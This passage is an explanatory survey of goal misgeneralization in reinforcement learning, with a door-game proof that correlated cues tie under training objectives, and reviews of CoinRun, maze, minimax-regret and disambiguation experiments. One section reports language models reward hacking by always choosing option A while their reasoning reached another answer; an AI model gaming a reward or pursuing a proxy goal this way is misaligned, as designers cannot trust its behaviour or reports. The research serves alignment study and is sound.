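Both cues score 80% on pooled reward. A penalty on unequal performance is zero for both, because each cue fails 20% of the time in every environment. Invariant risk minimization accepts both, because the best prediction from either one is the same in every environment. An environment classifier gets the same input from the lamp's position as from the star's. A bisimulation metric can't show that the lamp is irrelevant, because no two states in the data differ only in the lamp's position.

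Invariant causal prediction at least reveals the problem. Suppose the host paints the star on the left-hand door 50% of the time in environment 1 and 70% in environment 2. The prize is then behind that door 50% and 62% of the time, so the empty set of predictors fails the test. The star alone, the lamp alone and the pair all pass. No variable belongs to every passing set, so the procedure returns no causes. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* by Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017) suggests reporting a "defining set" in such cases, a smallest group of variables that overlaps every passing set. Here that set is the star and the lamp, so at least one of them is a cause of the prize's location, but the data can't show which.

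Heinze-Deml and colleagues had this problem when looking for causes of countries' fertility rates, using continents as environments. Infant mortality and under-five mortality were so closely correlated that either could replace the other. Three sets of variables passed the invariance test, one containing under-five mortality and two containing infant mortality, but no variable appeared in all three. The researchers could still conclude that at least one of the two mortality rates affects fertility. That conclusion can be enough for a statistician, but an agent has to choose a door when the star is on one and the lamp is on the other.

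### The general proof

Let $x$ stand for everything the agent has observed and done so far in an episode. Let $g(x)$ be the goal feature, such as the door with the star, and let $c(x)$ be the cue, such as the door with the lamp. Assume that $g(x) = c(x)$ for every $x$ the training process can reach, in any training environment and with any sequence of actions. Take any rule $f$ that turns a feature into action probabilities, and use it to build two policies:

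$$\pi_g(a \mid x) = f(a \mid g(x)), \qquad \pi_c(a \mid x) = f(a \mid c(x)).$$

In environment $e$, a policy $\pi$ produces the trajectory $\tau$ with probability

$$P^e_\pi(\tau) = P^e(x_0) \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid x_t)\, P^e(r_t, x_{t+1} \mid x_t, a_t).$$

The proof takes three steps:

1. The factors $P^e$ describe the environment, so they are the same for both policies.
2. Training can reach every $x_t$ in a possible trajectory, so $g(x_t) = c(x_t)$ and the two policies give every action the same probability there.
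3. Both policies therefore produce every trajectory with the same probability in every training environment.

Any objective computed from those trajectories and the policies' outputs along them must give both policies the same score, whether it sums returns, penalizes their variance or uses only the return from the worst environment.

The argument also applies to learned features. If two encoders compute features in the same way, one from $g$ and the other from $c$, their features are identical on all the training data. Any classifier, dynamics model or decoder that uses them then has the same loss with either encoder. Augmented images are also training data, so the assumption that $g$ and $c$ are perfectly correlated must hold for them too. An augmentation that moved only the lamp would distinguish $g$ from $c$, but only because the designer had decided that the lamp doesn't matter.

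More environments of the same kind don't help, because each new host who hangs the lamp over the starred door adds an equal term to both scores. More data are useful only if the lamp can sometimes hang over a door without the star. If hosts hung it there once in every 1,000 games on average, the chance of seeing no such game in 5,000 would be about 0.7%. If they never do, that chance is 100% for any number of games.

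### Where the proof stops

The proof concerns the training objective and doesn't determine which of the tied solutions a network will find. That depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training procedure to reach some solutions more readily than others. For example, a penalty on the size of the network's weights isn't computed from the data alone and could favour either policy.

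The proof also assumes that the goal and the cue agree everywhere training can reach. If they agree only along successful paths, exploration can separate them. In Suau's corridor task, an agent that wanders can reach the door without the key. In the door game, no action by the player can separate the lamp from the star.

But two goals don't have to agree everywhere to cause trouble. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call a level $\theta$ non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal $\tilde R$ is also optimal for the intended goal $R$:

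$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi; \theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi; \theta),$$

where $V$ is the expected return. The two goals may reward some states differently, but an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly never loses any true reward, so training in that level can't discourage it. If every level available before deployment is like this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues say, a designer may need different assumptions from theirs.

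They also prove that a few distinguishing levels may not be enough. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and 1% of training levels are distinguishing. An agent that always pursues the proxy is optimal in the other 99%, so its average return is at most 0.01 below the best possible. Training that stops within 0.02 of the best possible average return could therefore produce this agent. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible but doesn't establish how likely it is.

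### Why the cue can have an advantage

Several invariance methods limit how much their features can hold, to remove irrelevant detail. When the star and the lamp always agree, such a limit can remove the star. A limit on information doesn't favor either cue. When both doors are equally likely, the star's position and the lamp's each carry one bit, and the two together also carry only one bit, because the second adds nothing to the first. A limit on the number of features may force the encoder to drop one of the cues, and nothing in the data favors dropping the lamp. A policy trained on features without the star can't learn to follow the star later, even from games in which the cues disagree, unless the encoder is also retrained.

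Noise can turn the tie into a preference for the cue. Suppose the paint has faded and the agent misreads the star 10% of the time. Following the star as it appears then wins

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 74\%$$

of games, while following the lamp still wins 80%. Both rates are the same in every environment, so an invariance test accepts both cues, and a method that then picks the higher return will pick the lamp.

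Real agents can have this problem. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) examined a maze task in which the agent had to reach a line-shaped object. The program shrank each image from 512 × 512 to 64 × 64 pixels before the agent saw it, which made the line invisible about half the time. If the line had always been in the same corner, going to that corner would have worked even when the line was invisible.

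### Defining a misgeneralized goal

Langosco and colleagues turn their criterion for goal misgeneralization into a calculation. They average the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ over the reward functions $R$ that an "agent" might be pursuing, and separately over the fixed, unoptimized rules $d$ that a "device" might be following:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\, \eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\, \eta_{\text{dev}}(d),$$

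where $\eta_{\text{agt}}$ and $\eta_{\text{dev}}$ say how plausible each candidate is before anyone sees the behaviour. A policy's goal has misgeneralized if its reward in the new environment is low and, on average over its trajectories there, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. The same quantities show which goals best explain the behaviour, since the probability of $R$ after seeing $\tau$ is proportional to $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$.

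The definition was tested on scripted behaviour in a 20 × 20 grid. One script always walked to where the goal had been in training, even after the goal moved. Its calculated probability of being an agent was 99.99%. Another script moved at random until it crossed a memorized route, and its probability was about 7%. A third script found the goal wherever it was and also scored 99.99%, so it is the first script's low reward that identifies it as a case of goal misgeneralization.

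In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) call the definition semi-formal because it leaves open how low the reward has to be. Langosco and colleagues also acknowledge that sensible starting probabilities for goals are hard to choose, and that the sums quickly become too large to compute in complex environments. In their video-game experiments, they therefore inferred the goal from the agent's behavior.

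### Coins, cheese, lines and keys

These experiments used modified Procgen games. The agents trained with PPO, generally on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, and the reward was correct throughout.

| Game | Training | Test | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere the agent can reach | Usually ignored the coin and ran to the end |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the upper right corner |
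| Maze with a line | A yellow line in a random place | A yellow gem and a red line | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

The 89% figure comes from 102 trials and excludes cases where the agent had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. The training reward fitted both lines and yellow things, so whether this was a failure depends on which the designer wanted.

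The keys and chests example is different because the proxy and the goal were not perfectly correlated. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Collecting every key is a good strategy when keys are scarce, but when they are plentiful it wastes time and lowers the discounted return. The agents still tried to collect every key, and sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the on-screen inventory. This is likely because they encountered keys more often than rewards, which made collecting keys easier to learn.

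In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced agents' tendency to run to the end of the level instead of pursuing the coin, and larger shares reduced it further. An agent that only runs to the end misses some coins in those levels, so training can correct it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training could fail to correct an agent when the difference is this small, but in CoinRun it mostly succeeded.

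The maze with cheese needed more variation. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right, agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. A small region weakens the cue, but heading for the upper right still brings the agent close to the cheese.

In CoinRun, a single training run also produced two different proxies, even though the policy, or actor, shared most of its network with the critic. The critic gave high values to positions near the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin had been in training, but the actor passed through the wall in all 114 trials. The critic had learned to value reaching the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. Even a perfect critic would therefore not guarantee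 that the actor pursues the right goal.

### What breaks the tie in practice

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy when it is easier to learn than the intended goal, either because it uses simpler features or because it provides more frequent feedback. Running right is plausibly simpler than recognizing a coin, but it can be hard to say in advance which feature is simpler for a network.

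The preference for the yellow gem over the red line looks like a general preference for colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this by training over 1,000 agents in a smaller maze where both objects were clearly visible. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. Most also preferred the yellow gem to a red line, though several had no preference. When the alternative was a green line, many chose the line, but others still chose the gem.

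The explanation seems to lie in how computers store colour. An image consists of red, green and blue channels, and pure yellow is full red plus full green, so an agent can find a yellow line in either the red or the green channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think agents that used the red channel went for the gem, while those that used the green channel went for the green line. In a version with black backgrounds, an agent's choice between a red and a green line accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between the gem and a red line. The training data didn't favour either channel, so which one an agent used could have been down to chance.

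Of 512 agents trained from different random seeds to reach a white line, exactly one was highly competent and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Testing a few of the others would not have shown a designer that training could produce such an agent.

### The effect of training history

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how earlier training affects what an agent pursues later. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents trained on one goal and others on two in succession. For 190 of the 298 agents, training also included a second object that gave no reward. They then tested each agent in 276 environments, one for every pair of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first over 100 episodes.

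The agents' choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object, fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs, predicted which object the agent would favour in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. Training had not required this consistency.

Three patterns stood out among the 108 agents that trained without a second object:

- Shape usually outweighed colour, with the cross having the strongest effect and black the weakest. The maze walls were also black.
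- Early goals persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds.
- A feature shared by both goals grew stronger and held back new ones. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross favoured red strongly but crosses only weakly.

The first pattern is the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues saw in their maze. The two studies used different images, objects and networks, so neither result supports a general rule about colour and shape.

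Brown and Young explain these patterns with a simple model. Every object has a value $v$, and training on a goal object $o_g$ raises its value to a target $v^*$. Other objects change in proportion to their similarity to the goal:

$$v_{\text{new}}(o) = v_{\text{old}}(o) + \big(v^* - v_{\text{old}}(o_g)\big)\, \frac{K(o, o_g)}{K(o_g, o_g)}.$$

The similarity $K$ comes from fitting the model to the agents' choices, and it also reflects how quickly training raises the value of each feature. This table shows an example that uses the fitted similarities. The target is 1, every value starts at 0 for simplicity, and each object's value is split between its features.

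| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.04 |
| Red diamond | 0.56 | −0.14 | 0.44 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.42 |

After first-stage training on a red diamond, a red cross has a value of 0.56 − 0.14 = 0.42. The second stage adds only the remaining 0.58, and part of that goes to red, so the cross ends at 0.25 instead of 0.67, even though the agent's last goal was a red cross. The diamond keeps nearly all its value because the second stage provides no evidence against it.

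Fitted to all 298 agents, the model predicted the favoured object in 87.7% of cases, again leaving out near-ties. A version that used only the last goal reached 77.3%, so history matters. The order of the goals matters less overall, since a version that ignored it reached 87.1%. When fitted only to agents with one goal, the model also did much better than chance on agents with two.

Each agent in this study used a single random seed, and all used the same type of network and learning algorithm. Because seeds mattered so much in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's work, the model's predictions are probably more reliable for typical agents than for unusual ones.

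### Could inductive bias favour the intended goal?

One reply to the proof is that a tie in the training objective is harmless if networks tend to learn the intended goal anyway. The proof does not rule out such a tendency, and there is some evidence for it.

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained language models on multiple-choice mathematics problems in which the correct answer was always option A. They then tested the models on 135 new problems with the correct answers in random positions. Many models had learned to pick A. Llama 3.1 8B chose A 94% of the time and got 31% right, compared with 82% after training on shuffled answers. But the larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems, even though they were trained with the same reward and data.

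Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because Mishra and colleagues found that susceptibility also varied between model families. The tie was also inexact, as in the faded star example. Always choosing A earns full marks in training, while solving the problems earns full marks only for a model that never makes mistakes. A model that already solves nearly every problem gains little by switching to A, which may be why some of the stronger models didn't switch.

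The models that did switch may still have been able to do the mathematics. In about two thirds of the test problems, Qwen2.5 3B wrote reasoning that led to the right answer but then selected the wrong option, according to another language model that judged the reasoning. The figure was 19% under a stricter check that only compared the final number in the reasoning with the correct answer. Further training on shuffled answers helped some models more than others. After this training, Qwen2.5 1.5B still chose A on about 84% of 50 questions from other subjects in two of the three runs.

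Inductive bias can favour the intended goal, and a model that can already do the task well may be more likely to have such a bias. But the bias doesn't depend on what the designer wants. Suppose two designers use the same network, seed and training data, in which every goal object is a yellow line. One wants an agent that collects lines, and the other wants one that collects yellow things, but they will get the same agent. If it later goes to a yellow gem, only the second designer will be satisfied, and neither could have learned this from the training reward.

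## What further information can tell the intended goal from the cue?

A training level where the goal and the cue call for different actions can show which one is intended, provided that the reward there is correct. In the star-and-lamp game, the lamp would hang over the door without the star, and the host would still show where the prize was. But if such levels are rare, ordinary training can still leave the agent following the proxy, as the previous section explained. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore propose training the agent on the levels where its reward falls furthest below what it could have earned.

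### Average return and worst-case regret

That shortfall is the agent's regret. For a policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$, with true reward $R$ and expected return $V^R$, it is

$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes average return over a fixed mix of training levels. Minimax regret training adds an adversary that chooses the mix $\Lambda$ to make regret as high as possible, and looks for the policy that achieves

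$$\min_\pi \max_\Lambda G^R(\pi;\Lambda).$$

The previous section illustrated Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem about ordinary training, which has a counterpart for minimax regret. In both theorems, returns lie between 0 and 1, $\alpha$ is the share of distinguishing levels in the training mix, and the optimization error $\varepsilon$ is how far from the best possible score training may stop.

- If $\alpha$ is no greater than $\varepsilon$, a policy that pursues the proxy at the expense of the intended goal after deployment can still pass ordinary training.
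- Any policy that passes minimax regret training earns within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return after deployment, whatever mix of levels it meets there.

In the second proof, an agent that can see which level it is in could, in principle, play every level perfectly, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum therefore has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on any mix of levels the adversary could have chosen, including the one it meets after deployment.

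Suppose the host separates the star and the lamp in 1% of training games and in 90% of games after deployment. A win scores 1, and training stops within 0.01 of the best score. When the star and the lamp are separated, following the lamp wins 20% of the time instead of 80%, so its regret in those games is 0.6.

| Policy | Average shortfall in training | Worst-case regret | Average shortfall after deployment |
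|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the star | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follow the lamp | 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006 | 0.6 | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 |

The lamp-follower passes ordinary training because 0.006 is below 0.01. It fails minimax regret training because the adversary is free to pick only games in which the cues disagree.

If the adversary's choice falls short of the highest regret by up to $\eta$, the policy is still within $\varepsilon + \eta$ of the best return, so the guarantee weakens gradually. An incorrect reward is a more serious problem. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in levels that distinguish the intended goal from the cue, but acknowledge that designers often get rewards wrong in these unusual cases. If the reward is wrong there, the adversary would give the agent extra practice at the wrong goal.

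### Finding the levels where the goals differ

In practice, researchers approximate the adversary with methods known as unsupervised environment design. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two of them with ordinary training:

- Domain randomization, the ordinary method, draws new levels from a fixed generator.
- Prioritized level replay draws levels from the same generator, estimates the agent's regret in each, and stores those with the highest estimates. The agent trains only on stored levels.
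- ACCEL also makes random edits to the levels it has just used for training, and stores the edited versions that have high regret.

In all three test worlds, a mouse moves through a 13 × 13 maze. The researchers varied how often the generator produced distinguishing levels, then tested the agents only on distinguishing levels.

| World | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share at which domain randomization succeeded |
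|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as chests | About 10% |

With 1% distinguishing levels, every regret-based method trained agents to find the cheese in the first world, while domain randomization still produced agents that went to the corner. The strongest version, ACCEL with exact knowledge of the regret, largely avoided goal misgeneralization in all three worlds at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 0.001%. It succeeded by filling its store with the rare levels in which the agent did badly.

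Training longer with domain randomization was not a good substitute for using regret-based methods. In the dish world, domain randomization was still less robust after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods were after 200 million. The regret-based methods took about twice as long per training step, because they also had to play levels to estimate regret.

The thresholds in the table are specific to these tasks. In CoinRun, for example, putting the coin in a random place in 2% of levels was largely enough. In the dish world, the agent's observation repeated the dish's position six times but gave the cheese's only once, which made the dish an easier cue to learn. When the observation gave each position once, even domain randomization was fairly robust with few distinguishing levels.

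Choosing levels by lowest return instead of highest regret failed badly. In the corner world, unsolvable mazes made up around 80% of the stored levels in most settings, compared with about 18% of the levels produced by the generator of non-distinguishing levels. An agent learns nothing from a maze in which it can't reach the cheese. Choosing by regret avoids this problem because even the best policy earns nothing in an unsolvable maze, so every policy's regret there is zero.

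### When regret is hard to estimate

Calculating exact regret requires knowing the best possible return. For keys and chests, the researchers' program found this by checking 21,600 possible collection orders in each level, which would be impractical in most larger tasks. The practical alternative is to compare the agent's current average return with the highest return it has achieved in that level.

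This estimate failed in the keys and chests world. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. With so few chests, the agent was unlikely to get a high return by chance. Suppose the best possible return is 2.5, the agent averages 1.2, and its highest return so far is 1.3. Its true regret is 1.3, but the estimate is only 0.1, so the adversary passes over a level that the agent needs to train on. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization.

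Regret-based selection also can't choose levels that are never produced. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could move walls and the mouse but not the cheese, so they never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. The regret-based methods therefore failed when the generator produced no distinguishing levels. In a further experiment, edits could move the cheese at random or change the numbers of keys and chests, and ACCEL could then prevent goal misgeneralization even without distinguishing levels from the generator. The designer doesn't have to know the proxy but must allow edits that can separate it from the goal, which in the door game means edits that can move the lamp.

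Choosing levels by regret can also fail when levels differ in ways the agent can't see. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) describe two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent but have the goal at opposite ends. Reaching the goal earns 1 and reaching the other end earns −1. The agent can only guess, for an average of 0, while an agent that knew the maze would earn 1, so its regret of 1 can't be reduced. In a set of ordinary mazes, reaching the goal earns 0.9, so regret there never exceeds 0.9. The adversary therefore keeps choosing the T-shaped mazes, and the agent may never learn to solve the ordinary ones. If the levels that distinguish the goal from the proxy were among the ordinary mazes, the agent could go on pursuing the proxy.

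Beukman and colleagues' method, ReMiDi, fixes the agent's behaviour in the levels with the highest regret, minimizes the worst regret in the remaining levels without changing that behaviour, and then repeats both steps. It significantly outperformed standard regret-based training in settings where much of the regret was unavoidable.

### Learning several goals that fit the data

Sometimes a designer can observe new situations but has no rewards for them. The designer can then train several predictors that agree on the training data but differ on the new cases, and ask a person which is right. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, do this for classification with a network that has several output heads. The heads $f_i$ minimize

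$$\sum_i L(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \ne j} I(f_i, f_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i L_{\text{reg}}(f_i).$$

The first term is the error on labelled training data. The second is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on unlabelled new data, which is zero when the predictions are independent. The last term discourages a head from making the same prediction for every new case.

In the door game, the new data would be pictures of the two doors without the prize's location. If the lamp hangs over the starred door in half of these pictures, a star-following head and a lamp-following head have zero mutual information, so the method favours learning one of each. If the lamp always hangs over the door without the star, each head's answer determines the other's, and the method would penalize this pair as heavily as two identical heads. The unlabelled data therefore need to include cases where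 the cues agree and cases where they disagree.

After training, the method collects labels for the cases where the heads disagree most. Because the prize is a noisy target, a single label would wrongly favour the lamp 20% of the time. The majority of three labels would favour the star about 90% of the time.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on bird photographs. In the training pictures, every waterbird had a water background and every landbird a land background. Accuracy on each method's worst group of test pictures was 82.4% for theirs and 34.8% for an ordinary pair of networks. With only 4 labels from the new data, their method beat two others that used 128. Each training step takes only about twice as much computation as usual, but the method needs unlabelled data that break the correlation. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) proposes a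 way to avoid needing a separate set of such data.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, applied a similar idea to an agent, using a proprietary algorithm called ACE. It works in five steps:

1. Train in levels with the coin at the right-hand end, and record which situations earn reward.
2. Explore 50 levels with relocated coins, without receiving any reward.
3. Learn two reward functions that fit the original rewards but differ in the new levels.
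4. Show a person an image that each function scores highly, and ask which one shows success.
5. Train in the new levels on the chosen function for 100,000 steps.

One function rewarded reaching the coin and the other rewarded reaching the right-hand end. The researchers tested each agent on 50,000 new levels with relocated coins.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right, sometimes jumping | 55.50% |
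| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of the two reward functions | 65.42% |
| ACE, function chosen by a person | 71.70% |

The person's choice gave one bit of information. The third agent improved without that bit by pursuing both goals, which is possible when an agent can pick up the coin and then continue to the right. This wouldn't work in the door game, where the player can open only one door.

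Armstrong and colleagues claim in their subtitle to solve goal misgeneralization, but their agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. Some of those failures may be due to a lack of skill, because the agent also has to avoid monsters and lava. The researchers tested only this game, and the agent needed access to the new levels before the final test.

### Asking an expert

An agent could instead wait until it meets something unfamiliar and then ask for help. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024). They trained one agent with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, and a second agent, the expert, with coins in random places. In levels with relocated coins, the first agent could ask the expert to choose its next action.

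In the simplest versions, the agent asked when it was unsure what to do, for example when its most likely action had an unusually low probability. This improved performance, but the agent rarely asked when it came across the coin, and usually did so only after it had passed the coin and reached the right-hand wall. A detector trained to recognize unusual observations did better, especially when it used the agent's internal features instead of the image.

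However, asking at random moments did about as well as the best detector and significantly better than asking when the agent was unsure. Random requests probably worked because they often came early enough for the expert to lead the agent to the coin.

To find out why the agent didn't react to the coin, Trinh and colleagues trained two more policies to decide when to ask for help, this time on the test levels. Both greatly outperformed the earlier methods. The policy that saw the image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy that saw only the agent's features asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. This second policy had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often was. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features probably don't represent the coin at all.

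This is a practical example of the earlier problem with encoders that drop one of two perfectly correlated features. Trinh and colleagues left the cost of an expert's time out of the reward because it varies so much between applications. They instead compared methods at equal rates of queries to the expert.

People can also inspect a policy before deployment, if it is simple enough to read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains decision-tree policies with a method called SYMPOL. In one case study, an agent learned to cross a small grid where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The tree showed that the agent had learned enough to solve this grid but had not learned the general goal. The researchers then built test levels with the goal and lava in other places. Reading a tree takes little effort, but this was a very small world, and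 the reader has to know which goal the designer intended.

### Describing the goal in words

A task description in natural language can distinguish between goals that the reward did not separate. For example, "get the coin, wherever it is" rules out running to the right-hand end as the goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that Starace explored giving agents such descriptions in a 2023 thesis, to make them more likely to learn the right goal.

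An instruction in words helps only if the agent connects the words with the right features. Suppose the agent reads "go to the starred door" before every game, and the lamp always hangs over that door. An agent that responds to the sentence by following the lamp gets the same reward as one that follows the star, so the proof in the previous section still applies. The agent needs other experience of the word "star", such as tasks with stars but no lamps, or earlier training on captioned pictures.

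Rewarding an agent for following instructions is also difficult. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (2018) points out that a hand-written reward needs a program that can judge whether the agent has carried out each instruction. It proposes learning this judgement instead, and tests the method on tasks where a hand-written reward is available for comparison. But a learned judgement can also rely on spurious cues. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) suggests that language could make a reward model generalize in ways that people find more predictable, but warns that the model's internal representations may not match short phrases unless its designers train them to.

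A language model can also supply some of the missing information. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) uses a language model to identify situations where the agent is likely to fail, then trains a reward model on the language model's preferences about the agent's behaviour there. This reduces the need for human labels but assumes that the language model's preferences reflect what the designer wants.

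### Giving a stability test something to detect

Information that separates the goal from the cue also makes invariance methods useful again. Suppose the lamp always hangs over the starred door in environment 1, but over the other door in some games in environment 2. Following the star wins 80% of the time in both environments. The next table shows how often following the lamp wins in environment 2, and roughly how many games are needed in each environment for the change in the lamp's success rate to equal three standard errors.

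| Games in environment 2 with the cues apart | Lamp's success there | Games needed in each environment |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | No number is enough |
| 1% | 79.4% | 81,000 |
| 10% | 74% | 880 |
| 100% | 20% | 8 |

It therefore helps to put the distinguishing levels in one environment instead of spreading them evenly. If the cues were separated in 10% of games in *both* environments, following the lamp would win 74% of the time in each and would pass a stability test. Ordinary training could still favour the star, because following it would win 80% of the time.

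Invariance helps most when the intended goal is harder to perceive than the cue. In the faded-star example, following the star wins 74% of games in both environments. Following the lamp wins 80% in environment 1 and 74% in environment 2, where the star and lamp are apart in 10% of games. A learner that can use only one cue and trains on an equal mix of the two environments would choose the lamp, which averages 77%. A stability test would select the star despite its lower average, because only the star's success rate is the same in both environments.

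A designer could build the second environment from high-regret levels, expert corrections or labels for the cases where several predictors disagree. Brown and Young's model, which predicts what an agent will pursue from its training history, might suggest which cues to separate first. Abdel Sadek and colleagues didn't combine regret-based selection with an invariance test. A designer who did so would need to select levels by their layout, not by the luck of a single attempt. If the adversary kept games simply because the agent had lost them, the prize would be behind the unstarred door unusually often in the second environment, and the test could reject the star as well.
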